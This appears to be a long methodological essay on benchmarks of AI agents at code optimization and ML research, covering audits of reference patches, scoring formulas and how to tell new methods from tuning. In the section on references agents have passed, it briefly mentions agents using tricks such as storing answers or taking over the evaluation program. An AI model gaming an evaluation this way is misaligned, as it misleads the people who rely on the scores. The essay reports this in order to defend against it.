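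*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) narrowed 102,241 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) to 140 tasks. Instead of adding separate performance tests, it timed the projects' own unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a function gives the right answer. These unit tests took 0.28 seconds on average with the original code. *SWE-Perf* ran each test 20 times with the original code and 20 times with the expert's, then reduced the original times by 1 percent, 2 percent and so on until the expert's version was no longer significantly faster. The minimum gain is the largest reduction that still left a significant difference, and a test qualified only if its minimum gain was above 5 percent. By this conservative measure, the expert patches gained 10.85 percent on average, and the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, gained 2.26 percent.

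For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues began with 96,457 pull requests. Automatic filters and checks that the code still ran left 1,041. They spent about 200 hours, or 12 minutes per pull request, writing scripts that run the code the expert had made faster. They kept the 498 tasks in which the expert's patch shortened the script's average running time by more than two standard deviations of the patched code's times. The agent's score on a task is its speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the script 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the score is 1.2/5 = 0.24.

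All three teams timed the expert's patch themselves and kept only tasks on which it did well. Any luck in those timings therefore favors the expert, because the teams did not select tasks by how fast an agent's patch ran.

### Replaying 740 reference patches

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published an audit of the three benchmarks. They ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for a total of 12 runs per patch. The four types had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but two used Intel chips and two used AMD chips, from generations that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025.

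| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Reference faster than the original code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation between replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

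GSO's references are better than the figure of 39 out of 102 suggests. The typical reference cuts the running time by more than half, and 91 references were faster than the original code every time. But GSO's rule requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on every selected test for a task (or 1.1× for some tasks with few tests), so a task fails if one test falls short in one replay. Even a task with a 95 percent chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54 percent of the time, if the replays were independent. SWE-fficiency has a single workload per task and requires only a gain that is clearly larger than the noise, so its 411 out of 498 reflects an easier rule as well as good references. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their all-replay requirement may exclude usable tasks.

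The problem with SWE-Perf is more serious. Its running times varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks, but its median gain was only 0.03 percent, so the variation was about 43 times as large as the gain. On 101 of 138 tasks, the median change was within five percentage points of zero. A 5 percent gain on a test that takes 0.28 seconds is 14 milliseconds, and small disturbances can easily hide a difference of that size or create a false one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the causes are the low 5 percent threshold and the use of ordinary unit tests, which may barely run the code the expert improved.

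How He and colleagues selected their tests probably contributed too. They first timed every unit test three times per version of the code, and one project has more than 220,000 test cases. With so many tests, some will look much faster by chance. The 20 later runs should have removed most of these chance results, but repetition doesn't remove a disturbance that lasts the whole session and affects only one version. Since most of the expert gains did not appear on other machines, the gap between 10.85 and 2.26 percent is weak evidence that agents are worse than experts at this work.

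Shetty and colleagues say that the machine doesn't affect GSO's success rate, because the agent's code and the expert's run on the same one. They checked this on three machines with different core counts and amounts of memory. Running both programs on one machine cancels any effect that slows them equally, but the expert's patch can still lose its advantage over the original code. Code that runs at 95 percent of the expert's speed counts as a success, so an agent that returns the original code unchanged would succeed wherever the expert's speedup is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05×. Of the 98 GSO references that ran in every replay, seven failed to beat the original code in at least one replay, and an agent could have matched the expert there by returning that code unchanged.

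### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Eight OpenHands agents, each using a different model, appear on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently. The last column of the table shows SWE-fficiency's ranking after Chen and colleagues limited how much one bad result could lower an agent's score.

| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with limited penalty |
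|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

SWE-fficiency combines the task scores with a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum score of 0.001 on the last one would have an overall score of 0.33. Across the eight agents, each agent's ten lowest-scoring tasks out of 498 carried between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of the total weight. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task carried a third of the weight, and matching the expert on it would have raised the model's overall score from 0.225 to 0.339.

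The reference patches help determine which tasks have this much influence. If an agent's patch breaks the code, Ma and colleagues score it as if the agent had changed nothing, so its score is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. A failure therefore scores 0.83 if the expert's speedup was 1.2×, but 0.001 if it was 1,000×. As a result, a few expert patches with very large speedups can affect the overall score more than hundreds of ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 wrote faster code than the expert on 52 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43 percent, yet GPT-5.2's overall score was only 0.148.

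This sensitivity may also explain an inconsistency in Ma and colleagues' own results. They timed three agents' patches three times on one type of machine and found that the overall scores hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.048, GPT-5 Mini 0.021 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.008. In the benchmark's main results, the order is reversed, with Claude at 0.024, GPT-5 Mini at 0.039 and Gemini at 0.041. They don't explain the difference, but the agents may have written new patches in between. Timing the same patches repeatedly can't show how much an agent's score would change on a second attempt.

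To limit the penalty, Chen and colleagues counted every task score below 0.5 as 0.5. Six of the eight agents changed rank, and the new ranking disagrees with GSO's on only three pairs of agents. Most of the original disagreement seems to come from a few very low scores. The tasks also matter, since the rankings still disagreed on six pairs when Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results. They don't recommend 0.5 as the correct limit. A company that plans to install an agent's patches without review has good reason to care about the worst results, while someone who wants to know how often agents match experts would do better to count successes.

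### References that agents have passed

When GSO appeared in May 2025, the best agent succeeded on fewer than 5 percent of its tasks. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41 percent. Chen and colleagues found the best result among ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose references had passed every replay. At least one submission beat the original code on 449 of these tasks, and at least one matched or beat the reference on 384, or 85 percent. On the other 66, the best submission typically achieved 85 to 88 percent of the expert's speedup. About half of these submissions used the same general kind of optimization as the expert but applied it less thoroughly.

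The 384 is an optimistic count for those agents. No single agent beat the expert that often, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 258 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks. Choosing the best of ten patches also gives random variation in timing ten chances to favor the agents. Some fast patches may be illegitimate too, and the GSO leaderboard now includes a second score that penalizes tricks such as storing answers or taking over the evaluation program. However, the submissions date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models would presumably beat more of the references.

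Some of the models' wins over expert solutions are clearly real. In one GSO task, the expert sped up the reading of image files by adding a simple check. The model o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the necessary information about each frame, without decompressing the frame. Its running time grew in proportion to the size of the problem rather than the square of that size.

An agent can't beat the expert just by remembering the expert's patch, so Shetty and colleagues argue that such wins are evidence of real ability. However, an agent could still win from memory if the project's developers later improved the same function again and the model remembers that version. Shetty and colleagues also cited the low scores of 2025 as a reason not to worry about memorized solutions, but that reason no longer applies.

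### A procedure for designers

The designer should first time the reference solution and the original code on the machines that will run the agents' code for timing, with the same memory, number of processors and evaluation program. Alternating between the two programs over several sessions reduces the risk that a temporary disturbance affects only one of them. If the test will run on several types of machine, the designer should repeat the timings on each.

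The difference between the two programs' runtimes must then be clearly larger than the noise. In the toy task, an expert script that takes 300 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 passes easily against an original that takes 600. If the expert script took 594 seconds, the 6-second gain would be smaller than two standard deviations, and the designer should drop the task or find a better reference. SWE-fficiency's rule uses only the variation in the expert version's runtime. Including the original's variation is safer, since a few slow runs of the original can make any patch look good.

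The reference's speedup over the original code must also exceed the tolerance in the scoring rule. If 95 percent of the reference's speed counts as a match, the reference has to be well over 1.05 times as fast as the original. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2×, so unchanged code runs at no more than 83 percent of the reference's speed and correctly fails.

The next step is to record who wrote the reference solution, when, on what hardware, in how many hours and with what tools. For example, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the success threshold for RE-Bench is the average score of experts who worked for between seven and nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. A reader who knows this can say that a successful agent matched the average score that experts reached in about a working day with AI tools available,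 which is more informative than "expert level."

The record should also include the date the solution became public, so that readers can compare it with the end of a model's training data. Commissioning a new solution, as RExBench did with its unpublished experiments, costs more but avoids the risk that the model trained on it. The agent must not have access to the reference solution at any point during the test, whatever the solution's source.

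The designer should replace the reference once agents match it in most of their runs, not just in the best of ten. The easiest replacement is the fastest agent solution that passes a careful human review. The top of the scale then no longer shows what a person can do, so the designer should keep the human solution marked on the scale as a second point. A designer who keeps the agents' old submissions can time them again against the new reference, so that old and new scores stay comparable.

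Raising the threshold is a quicker remedy. The required share of the expert's speedup is already an adjustable difficulty setting on the GSO leaderboard. A designer could require 120 percent of the expert's speed, but this works only where the expert left enough room for improvement. For a GPU kernel, the designer can use the hardware limit to rule out an impossible target in advance. For most other programs, nobody knows whether the target is possible until an agent or a person reaches it.

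## Turning results into a score

Once a designer has timed the starter code and the reference solution, the designer needs a formula to turn the agent's result into a score. The same results can put an agent first under one formula and last under another.

### Four scores for the same program

Suppose that in the toy task, with its 600-second starter and 300-second reference, the agent submits a script that takes 360 seconds. Four formulas in current use give four different scores:

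- Speedup = starter time / agent time = 600/360 = 1.67
- Gap closed = (starter time − agent time) / (starter time − reference time) = 240/300 = 0.80
- Ratio to the reference = reference time / agent time = 300/360 = 0.83
- Two-part scale = 0.1 + 0.9 × (starter time − agent time) / (starter time − optimum) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 240/600 = 0.46

MLRC-Bench, a set of tasks from research competitions, uses gap closed as its main score. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula in their speedrun benchmark and call it the "fraction of speedup recovered." The Singularity-Index averages the ratio to the human result over six tasks. When higher results are better, as with accuracy or income, the ratio becomes the agent's result divided by the reference's.

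The two-part scale comes from *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which agents try to improve the training algorithms in ten research repositories. The algorithm supplied with each repository scores 0.1, and the best conceivable result scores 1.0. The formula above applies to submissions that beat the starter, while worse ones score between 0 and 0.1. Chi and colleagues wanted the score to distinguish between failures too, partly because developers might use the benchmark to train agents, which learn little from only a pass or fail. The toy calculation uses zero seconds as the optimum because no program can take less.

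Now suppose the designer supplies a 400-second starter and the agent still delivers a 360-second script:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | 600-second starter | 400-second starter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | Never finishes | As fast as the starter | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Gap closed | As fast as the starter | As fast as the reference | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Ratio to the reference | Never finishes | As fast as the reference | 0.83 | 0.83 |
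| Two-part scale | No useful result | The optimum | 0.46 | 0.19 |

With the 400-second starter, the speedup, the gap closed and the two-part score all fall, although the agent's program is the same. The ratio to the reference stays at 0.83 because it doesn't include the starter's time. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much of the score the starter would have earned by itself. Returning the 600-second starter unchanged scores 0.50, and returning the 400-second starter scores 0.75. A score of 0.83 is therefore a large improvement over the slower starter and a small one over the faster starter.

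On the post-training task in Singularity-Bench, the ratio of an agent's score to the human result can hide how little the agent improved the original model. Zhou and colleagues report that the original model solved 38.4 percent of the test problems, the model that MiniMax M3 trained in Claude Code solved 39.2 percent, and the human system solved 53.9 percent. MiniMax M3's ratio to the human result is 0.73, but it closed only about 5 percent of the gap between the original model and the human system. Opus 5.5 does well on both measures, with a ratio of 0.99 and 96 percent of the gap closed.

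### MLRC-Bench and the 9.3 percent result

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven tasks from competitions at machine learning conferences, such as predicting rainfall from satellite images and making a trained model forget part of its training data. The agent gets a simple working baseline and may edit only the directory that holds the method. The framework picks the version that did best on development data and runs it on the test data. Scores are scaled so that the baseline gets 0 and the top human entry gets 100.

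The best agent used gemini-exp-1206, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, and closed 9.3 percent of the gap on average, counting the best of eight attempts at each task. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because all five models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025 and a current model would presumably close much more of the gap. The version of *MLRC-Bench* in the NeurIPS proceedings gives the same figure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* page lists seven agents, the same number as the original study, so there seem to be no public results for newer models.

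The average was hard to interpret even in 2025, because two thirds of it came from rainfall prediction, where the agent closed 43.1 percent of the gap. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 3.7 percent. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues suspect that agents did well on rainfall prediction because similar solutions are easy to find online.

They also publish each agent's percentage improvement over the baseline, which lets a reader calculate the ratio of its result to the top human result. That ratio averages 0.40 for the Gemini agent and 0.34 for the unchanged baseline. The same runs can therefore be accurately described as closing 9 percent of the gap between the baseline and the top human result, or as reaching 40 percent of the human result.

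The ranking of the models also depends on the formula. The third column below recomputes the gap closed with every result worse than the baseline counted as 0:

| Model | Gap closed | Gap closed, losses counted as 0 | Improvement over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3% | 7.1% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 8.7% | 20.6% |
| o3-mini | 4.2% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
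| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.2% | 9.0% | 31.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks last by gap closed but first by percentage improvement over the baseline. On the forgetting task, its method did 58.6 percent worse than the baseline and the top human entry did 61.9 percent better, so Claude's gap-closed score was −94.7. On the task of finding hidden phrases that trigger malicious behavior in a model, Claude improved on the baseline by 248 percent. That baseline was close to random guessing, and the top human entry improved on it by 621 percent, so Claude closed only 40 percent of the gap. Large gains over weak baselines therefore count for more when entries are ranked by percentage improvement, and a single bad failure counts for more when they are ranked by gap closed.

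Counting losses as 0 makes sense if the user can test the agent's method and keep the baseline when the method is worse. Scored this way, Claude does nearly as well as Gemini. If nobody would check the method before using it, the negative score should stay.

With only seven tasks, one or two results can also decide a comparison between two versions of the same agent. When the researchers gave GPT-4o ideas from strong human solutions, its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5 percent. This is poor evidence that human ideas hurt performance, because the average fell only after a drop in the rainfall score from 47.5 to 12.3 outweighed a large improvement on the forgetting task.

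A designer could ask a language model to grade the solutions instead of using these formulas. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1. Its ratings of how innovative the solutions were had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well they worked, so such ratings can't replace a measured result.

### Units and logarithms

Percentage improvements are hard to average because they depend on what the metric measures, such as accuracy or error. Moukpe and colleagues score each task in DeltaML-Bench by the percentage improvement over the published result. On a task that recognizes gestures from wireless signals, the published accuracy is 93.94 percent, so a perfect model would score only 6.5 percent. On a task that predicts a property of molecules, the published error is 0.065, and a perfect model would score 100 percent. An agent that halved the error on both tasks would score 3.2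 percent on the first and 50 percent on the second. This may partly explain why five of the 48 tasks supplied most of the total gain.

The gap closed has no such ceiling problem, since the reference always scores 1, but it still depends on the unit. In the toy task it is 0.80 when the designer measures seconds. If the designer measures speed instead, in training runs per hour, the starter completes 6, the agent 10 and the expert 12, and the gap closed is 4/6 = 0.67. Taking logarithms first removes the discrepancy:

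log(600/360) / log(600/300) = log(10/6) / log(12/6) = 0.74

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count as equal progress, so going from 600 to 300 seconds is worth as much as going from 300 to 150.

The case for logarithms is strongest for perplexity, which is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. In one AI4AI-Bench task, the agent has to prune a language model, which means removing many of its weights while keeping its predictions as good as possible. The repository's own method gives a perplexity of 53.4, one submission reached 16.2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The submission therefore covered (53.4 − 16.2)/(53.4 − 1), or 71 percent, of the distance to a perfect predictor. But the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, fell from 3.98 to 2.79, only 30 percent of the way to its optimum of 0. Chi and colleagues use the logarithm,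 which gives the submission 0.37 on their scale, where raw perplexity would give 0.74.

The Singularity-Index uses plain perplexity for pre-training. Opus 5.5 reached 12.77 and the human system 14.17, a ratio of 1.11. The ratio of their losses would be only 1.04. The choice affects one of six terms, so the index barely changes, but a reader comparing pre-training with the other tasks could easily overestimate Opus 5.5's lead in pre-training.

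AIRS-Bench uses logarithms differently. Its normalized score takes the logarithm of the distance between a result and the optimum, as *AI Research Preference Models* explains. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent counts as much as raising it from 0 to 90, because each step cuts the error to a tenth. This is reasonable when the last few errors are the hardest to remove. However, a perfect result has an error of zero, which has no finite logarithm. *AIRA_2* therefore reports an infinite average score on the pronoun task, where at least one run got every answer right. Designers who use this scale need to cap the score, for example by counting a perfect result as half a wrong answer.

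### What the top of the scale stands for

A score of 1.0 on the two-part scale is often impossible to reach. A perplexity of 1 means predicting every token with certainty, which no model, pruned or not, can do for ordinary text. In the toy task, the expert's script scores only 0.55 with the 600-second starter. The average score in AI4AI-Bench, 0.166, therefore doesn't measure how far the agents are from human experts.

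Distance to the optimum is also a poor measure of difficulty. Of the 29 agent configurations that Chi and colleagues tested, 24 scored above 0.29 on the pruning task. On a task that combines many trained image models into one, the best score was 0.143, for raising accuracy from 68.6 to 70.1 percent. That task may have been harder, or it may have left less room to improve in practice. The formula treats both optima as equally attainable, so the pruning task has much more influence on the average.

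*MLS-Bench* puts a human result in the middle of its scale. The worst supplied baseline scores 0, the best scores 0.5, and the theoretical limit, if there is one, scores 1. For a metric with a limit, the formula is

score = ((result − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

where the exponent γ makes the best baseline score exactly 0.5. If a metric has no limit, the score follows a curve that approaches 1 without reaching it. The agent gets the full code of all the baselines, so it could score about 0.5 by copying the best one. Only a higher score is evidence of a better method than those it received. This is easier to interpret than a percentage of the distance to an unattainable optimum, but it depends on the designer having found strong baselines.

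### Failures, caps and averages

Evaluators often count a failed run as 0, but the cost of that 0 depends on the formula. Suppose one agent delivers the 360-second script in half its runs and a broken program in the other half. A second agent always returns the 600-second starter unchanged. Their averages are:

| Score | Succeeds half the time | Returns the starter |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 0.83 | 1.00 |
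| Gap closed | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ratio to the reference | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Two-part scale | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The agent that returned the starter code unchanged wins if results are scored by speedup or by ratio to the reference. Under a score based on how much of the gap between starter and reference was closed, a broken program scores no lower than the unchanged starter, so the agent that sometimes succeeds wins easily. If the user would fall back on the starter after a failure, the evaluator should give a failed run the starter's score under every formula.

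A lower limit on scores can also hide differences between bad results. In an AI4AI-Bench task where random guessing scores 50, one submission produced a model that scored 38.3. The formula would give this result a negative score, but the scale stops at 0, so the submission got the same score as an agent that submitted no model.

Capping each task's ratio at 1 stops a very good result on one task from making up for poor results on others. Zhou and colleagues set no cap, and Opus 5.5's six ratios average 1.25. With a cap, the average would be 1.00. The cap works for measuring how many parts of AI development an agent can handle as well as the human systems do. It would be a bad choice for tracking progress beyond that level, because an agent that matched every human system would get the same score as one that doubled every result.

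The type of average matters most when an agent fails a task. For Opus 5.5, which completed all six, a geometric mean would be 1.22 instead of 1.25. But a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, and six of the 11 agents failed at least one task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex failed one task and ranks fourth on the Singularity-Index with 0.70. The same model in Claude Code failed none and scored 0.49. A geometric mean would give the Codex agent 0 and the Claude Code agent 0.29, although the Claude Code agent did barely better than a failed engine on the inference task, where it earned less than 2 percent of the human system's income.

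*MLS-Bench* deliberately uses a geometric mean, but only to combine results for the same method in different settings. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 in three settings has an arithmetic mean of 0.57 and a geometric mean of 0.40. The lower figure is appropriate because the benchmark tests whether a method generalizes. There is less reason to penalize uneven results so heavily across unrelated tasks. SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean penalizes them even more heavily, and it let a single task account for a third of an agent's total weight.

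A few good runs can distort an average too. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as good as o3-mini at recovering speedrun improvements when measured by the plain mean. They also calculated the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Claude recovered almost nothing by that measure and fell behind DeepSeek-R1. Its runs often crashed but occasionally produced a large speedup. The plain mean is more relevant to a user who can run an agent many times and keep the best program, while the interquartile mean is closer to what a single run will probably produce.

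Counting successes avoids extreme values, but makes the score depend on where the threshold is set. *NatureBench* (2026) compares agents with the published results of 90 papers from *Nature*-family journals. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the published result on 47.8 percent of the tasks, but exceeded it by the required margin of 0.1, measured relative to that result, on only 17.8 percent.

### Gaps too small to divide by

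The fraction of the gap closed is unstable when the reference is barely better than the starter. If the starter takes 600 seconds and the reference takes 300, a 5-second error in the agent's time changes the score by 5/300, or about 0.02. If the reference takes 594 seconds, the same error changes the score by 5/6, or about 0.83. One such task can dominate an average over 20 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues left one speedrun record out of the benchmark because its whole gain came from a newer version of PyTorch. When they reran the human records on their own machines, they used the newer version for the earlier records too, and the gain disappeared. The formula would therefore have divided by a number close to zero. Using the published times instead would have produced a normal-looking score, but for an improvement that no longer existed on their machines.

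Speedup and the ratio to the reference don't divide by a difference, so they remain stable when the gap is small, but every competent agent then scores close to 1. A designer who wants to keep tasks with small gaps can add up the seconds saved on all tasks and divide by the total that the references saved. This weights each task by the size of its gap, so large gaps count heavily. In the speedrun, the first step from 45 to 31.4 minutes would supply about a third of the total. Adding up logarithms of the times instead would reduce this imbalance.

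### What to publish with a score

A reader can recompute any of these scores from the raw results, so a report should give the result of every run in its original unit and explain why any run failed. It should also give the same measurements for the starter, the baseline and the reference, taken on the same machines, and show how much they vary over repeated runs. Times copied from an earlier paper can't replace these measurements, as the PyTorch record shows.

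The report also has to state the complete formula, including the values that define 0 and 1, any logarithm, the upper and lower limits, the score for a failure, and the order in which the evaluator averages over runs and tasks. If the score uses the best of several attempts, as in MLRC-Bench, the report should state how many attempts there were and how the evaluator chose the best one. Wherever it gives a ratio to a reference, it should also give the score of the unchanged starter code.

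Chi and colleagues publish both the raw results and the converted scores for all 290 combinations of agent and task, so readers can check the formula. For results worse than the baseline, their formula uses the score of a model that has learned nothing. They list that score as infinite for the pruning task and one other, so the formula gives no usable answer. The published scores fit a simpler rule, 0.1 times the baseline's result divided by the submission's. For example, a result of 69.9 on the other task, where lower is better and the baseline is 65.8, received 0.094. The discrepancy has a tiny effect on the averages, but readers could not have found it without the raw results.

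For a small test, all of this takes little space. The designer of the toy task could report that the starter took 600 seconds and the expert's script 300, that four of the agent's runs took 350, 360, 360 and 370 seconds, that a fifth crashed, and that everything ran on the same GPU. A reader who disagrees with how the designer counted the crash could then quickly recalculate the score.

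## Telling a new method from tuning of the supplied code

In the toy task, an agent that cuts the running time from 600 to 360 seconds may have found a better learning rate or written a new training method. Its score is the same in both cases, so a reader has to look at what the agent changed to know whether it invented anything.

Changes to a training program fall roughly into two groups. Some affect how a run is executed, such as changes to its length, its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or batch size), which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) the program keeps, and how much of the model it trains. Others affect how the model learns, such as changes to the loss it minimizes, the supervision (the signal that indicates what a good answer is), the rule that updates its weights, and the data. One new line can replace the update rule and a thousand can leave it unchanged,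 so the size of an edit is a poor guide to which group it belongs in.

### What agents changed in AI4AI-Bench

Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench, published in August 2026, to separate these two kinds of change. Each of its ten research repositories uses a different family of training algorithm, such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or pruning. The agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU to improve the algorithm, and it can test ideas as often as it likes on an approximate measure that takes little compute. It submits only source code. The evaluator runs the code from a clean start for up to twelve hours, so nothing the agent trained carries over, and then measures the result with a test the agent has never run. For the baseline, the evaluator runs the repository's own algorithm under the same conditions.

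A submission can train for longer than the baseline under the same time limit. In one task, a language model learns to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The supplied algorithm finishes training in 46 minutes, but the instructions require the agent to submit a program that makes meaningful use of the twelve-hour limit, so a submission can train up to 16 times as long. This instruction may help explain why 96 percent of the submissions that Chi and colleagues classified changed how long the program trains or how often it saves.

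They tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort, making 290 attempts across 29 configurations. The mean score was 0.166, compared with 0.1 for the supplied algorithm, and 124 attempts scored below the supplied algorithm. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Luna the lowest, 0.117. Results varied widely by task. On Sokoban, five attempts solved all 512 test puzzles, while the supplied algorithm's model solved 87. On supervised fine-tuning, only two of 29 attempts visibly beat the baseline. Stronger models have come out since August, so these averages probably understate what current agents can do.

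A language model then read 280 of the submissions (all except those from Kimi K3) and found classifiable changes in 263. Of these, 141 changed only how the run was executed. The other 122 also changed how the model learned, most often by changing the loss (87 submissions) or the supervision (66); a submission could count in more than one category.

Some of the 122 may be closer to tuning than the label suggests. Changing the weight of an existing term in the loss counts as a change to how the model learns, although it may alter only one number. The boundary also depends on how a programmer wrote the code. Nanochat's attention pattern determines which layers use the whole text and which use only nearby words. Ning and colleagues list a change to this pattern among their program-level changes, while Ferreira and colleagues treat it as a hyperparameter because the script they used defines it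 in a single line.

### Why the higher scores are a correlation

The 122 submissions that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. The difference of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But almost half of it comes from one task, Sokoban, without which the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agents were not randomly assigned to change the learning procedure. The stronger models changed it more often, and they might have scored higher whatever they changed. Nearly every attempt on the pruning task also scored well, so if agents changed the learning procedure more often on that task, the average for attempts with such changes would rise even if the changes had no effect. Failed runs can explain only a little of the difference between the groups. Eleven submissions ran but produced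 no usable model and scored 0. Even if all of them were in the lower-scoring group, leaving them out would raise its average only from 0.126 to 0.137.

Researchers could measure the effect by removing the change in the learning procedure from a submission and rerunning it with everything else the same, or by randomly assigning agents different instructions. The default prompt in *MLS-Bench* counts a new loss function or update rule as a good contribution and excludes hyperparameter tuning. Agents did better when the prompt asked for engineering optimization instead, so telling every agent to change the learning procedure might lower scores.

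From the lowest to the highest level of reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that effort helps mainly by making agents willing to attempt such changes. But if submissions with such changes had averaged 0.226 at every effort level and the others 0.126, the larger share would have added only 0.56 × 0.100 = 0.056 to the mean score, about half of the rise.

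Higher effort also raised the median number of test evaluations in the Codex harness from 4 to 16 and the median number of edited lines from 18 to 246. At the lowest effort level, which only Codex offers, six of 30 attempts returned no model. From the second-lowest level to the highest, the three GPT-5.6 models in Codex improved from an average of 0.129 to 0.204, while the two Claude models barely improved, from 0.186 to 0.194. Claude Opus 5 solved every Sokoban puzzle at its three lowest effort levels but fewer than a quarter at its two highest.

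### One submission step by step

In the pruning task, the agent has to remove about 70 percent of the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older language model. The supplied algorithm scores the weights and removes the least important ones in a single pass, reaching a perplexity of 53.4.

One agent began by replacing the rule for choosing which weights to remove and adjusting the rest. An early attempt gave a perplexity of 572, far worse than the baseline. The agent found that its program had overwritten the first layer's stored input while deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, so the pruning step was reading data from layer 31. After pruning, the program trained the layers one at a time to imitate the original model's layers. It then trained the whole pruned model for 666 steps to match the original model's predictions, keeping the removed weights at zero. The perplexity fell to just over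 13.

The agent diagnosed a subtle error and assembled a pipeline that works much better, but the result doesn't show that its rule for removing weights is better than the supplied one. The supplied algorithm does no training after pruning, and the agent's pipeline does a lot. A reviewer could separate the two effects by applying the same training to a model pruned with the supplied rule. If that model's perplexity also fell to about 13, the gain would have come from the added training, a well-known way to repair the damage from pruning.

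The perfect Sokoban scores also came from a known idea, replacing reinforcement learning with imitation. The agents generated many puzzles, computed the best move at every step, and trained the model to copy those moves. One agent also let the model play and added the positions it reached, with the correct move for each, to the training data, a published method called DAgger. This drastically changes how the model learns, but it works only where a program can compute the right answer, and it doesn't improve the reinforcement learning algorithm for other tasks.

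In a third task, which combines 72 image models into one, an agent first built a test that took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to compare five ways of choosing the combination. Weights learned by gradient descent reached an accuracy of 0.7020, and a known greedy procedure reached 0.7025. The fast test was arguably the agent's most useful contribution, although it did not change the algorithm.

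### A classical optimizer on the same script

If agents mostly tune, software built for tuning should do about as well as they do. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on autoresearch, Karpathy's small training script. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script and gave them to classical optimizers, which use the numerical results of earlier runs, without a language model, to choose the next settings. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) estimates which values are more common among good results than among the rest and tries more of them. CMA-ES keeps a running average of promising settings and a record of how they vary together. Claude Opus 4.6 could rewrite anything in the training file.

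Every method started from the same script, with a validation loss of about 0.991 bits per byte, and had 24 hours of GPU training time in each of three runs:

| Method | What it could change | Mean best loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code in the file | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

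The difference between TPE and Opus 4.6 is 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error. Being able to rewrite the program gave Opus 4.6 no measurable advantage over an optimizer that adjusted 14 settings, at least on this small model. Opus 4.6 may still have done more than tune, because two searches can reach the same loss with different changes. Neither method reached the lowest possible loss, since the hybrid, Centaur, did better.

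Chi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the agent's edits act like hyperparameter search and perform worse than both classical methods. That fairly describes the results for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that reached only 0.9814 when it edited the code. But Opus 4.6 tied with TPE and had a slightly better average than CMA-ES.

TPE also benefited from how Karpathy wrote the script. He defined the main settings as named constants in capital letters, so a simple program could collect them, and Ferreira and colleagues set the permitted ranges by hand. If the settings were scattered over many files, somebody would have to find them and decide which were worth tuning before using TPE, whereas a coding agent can do that itself.

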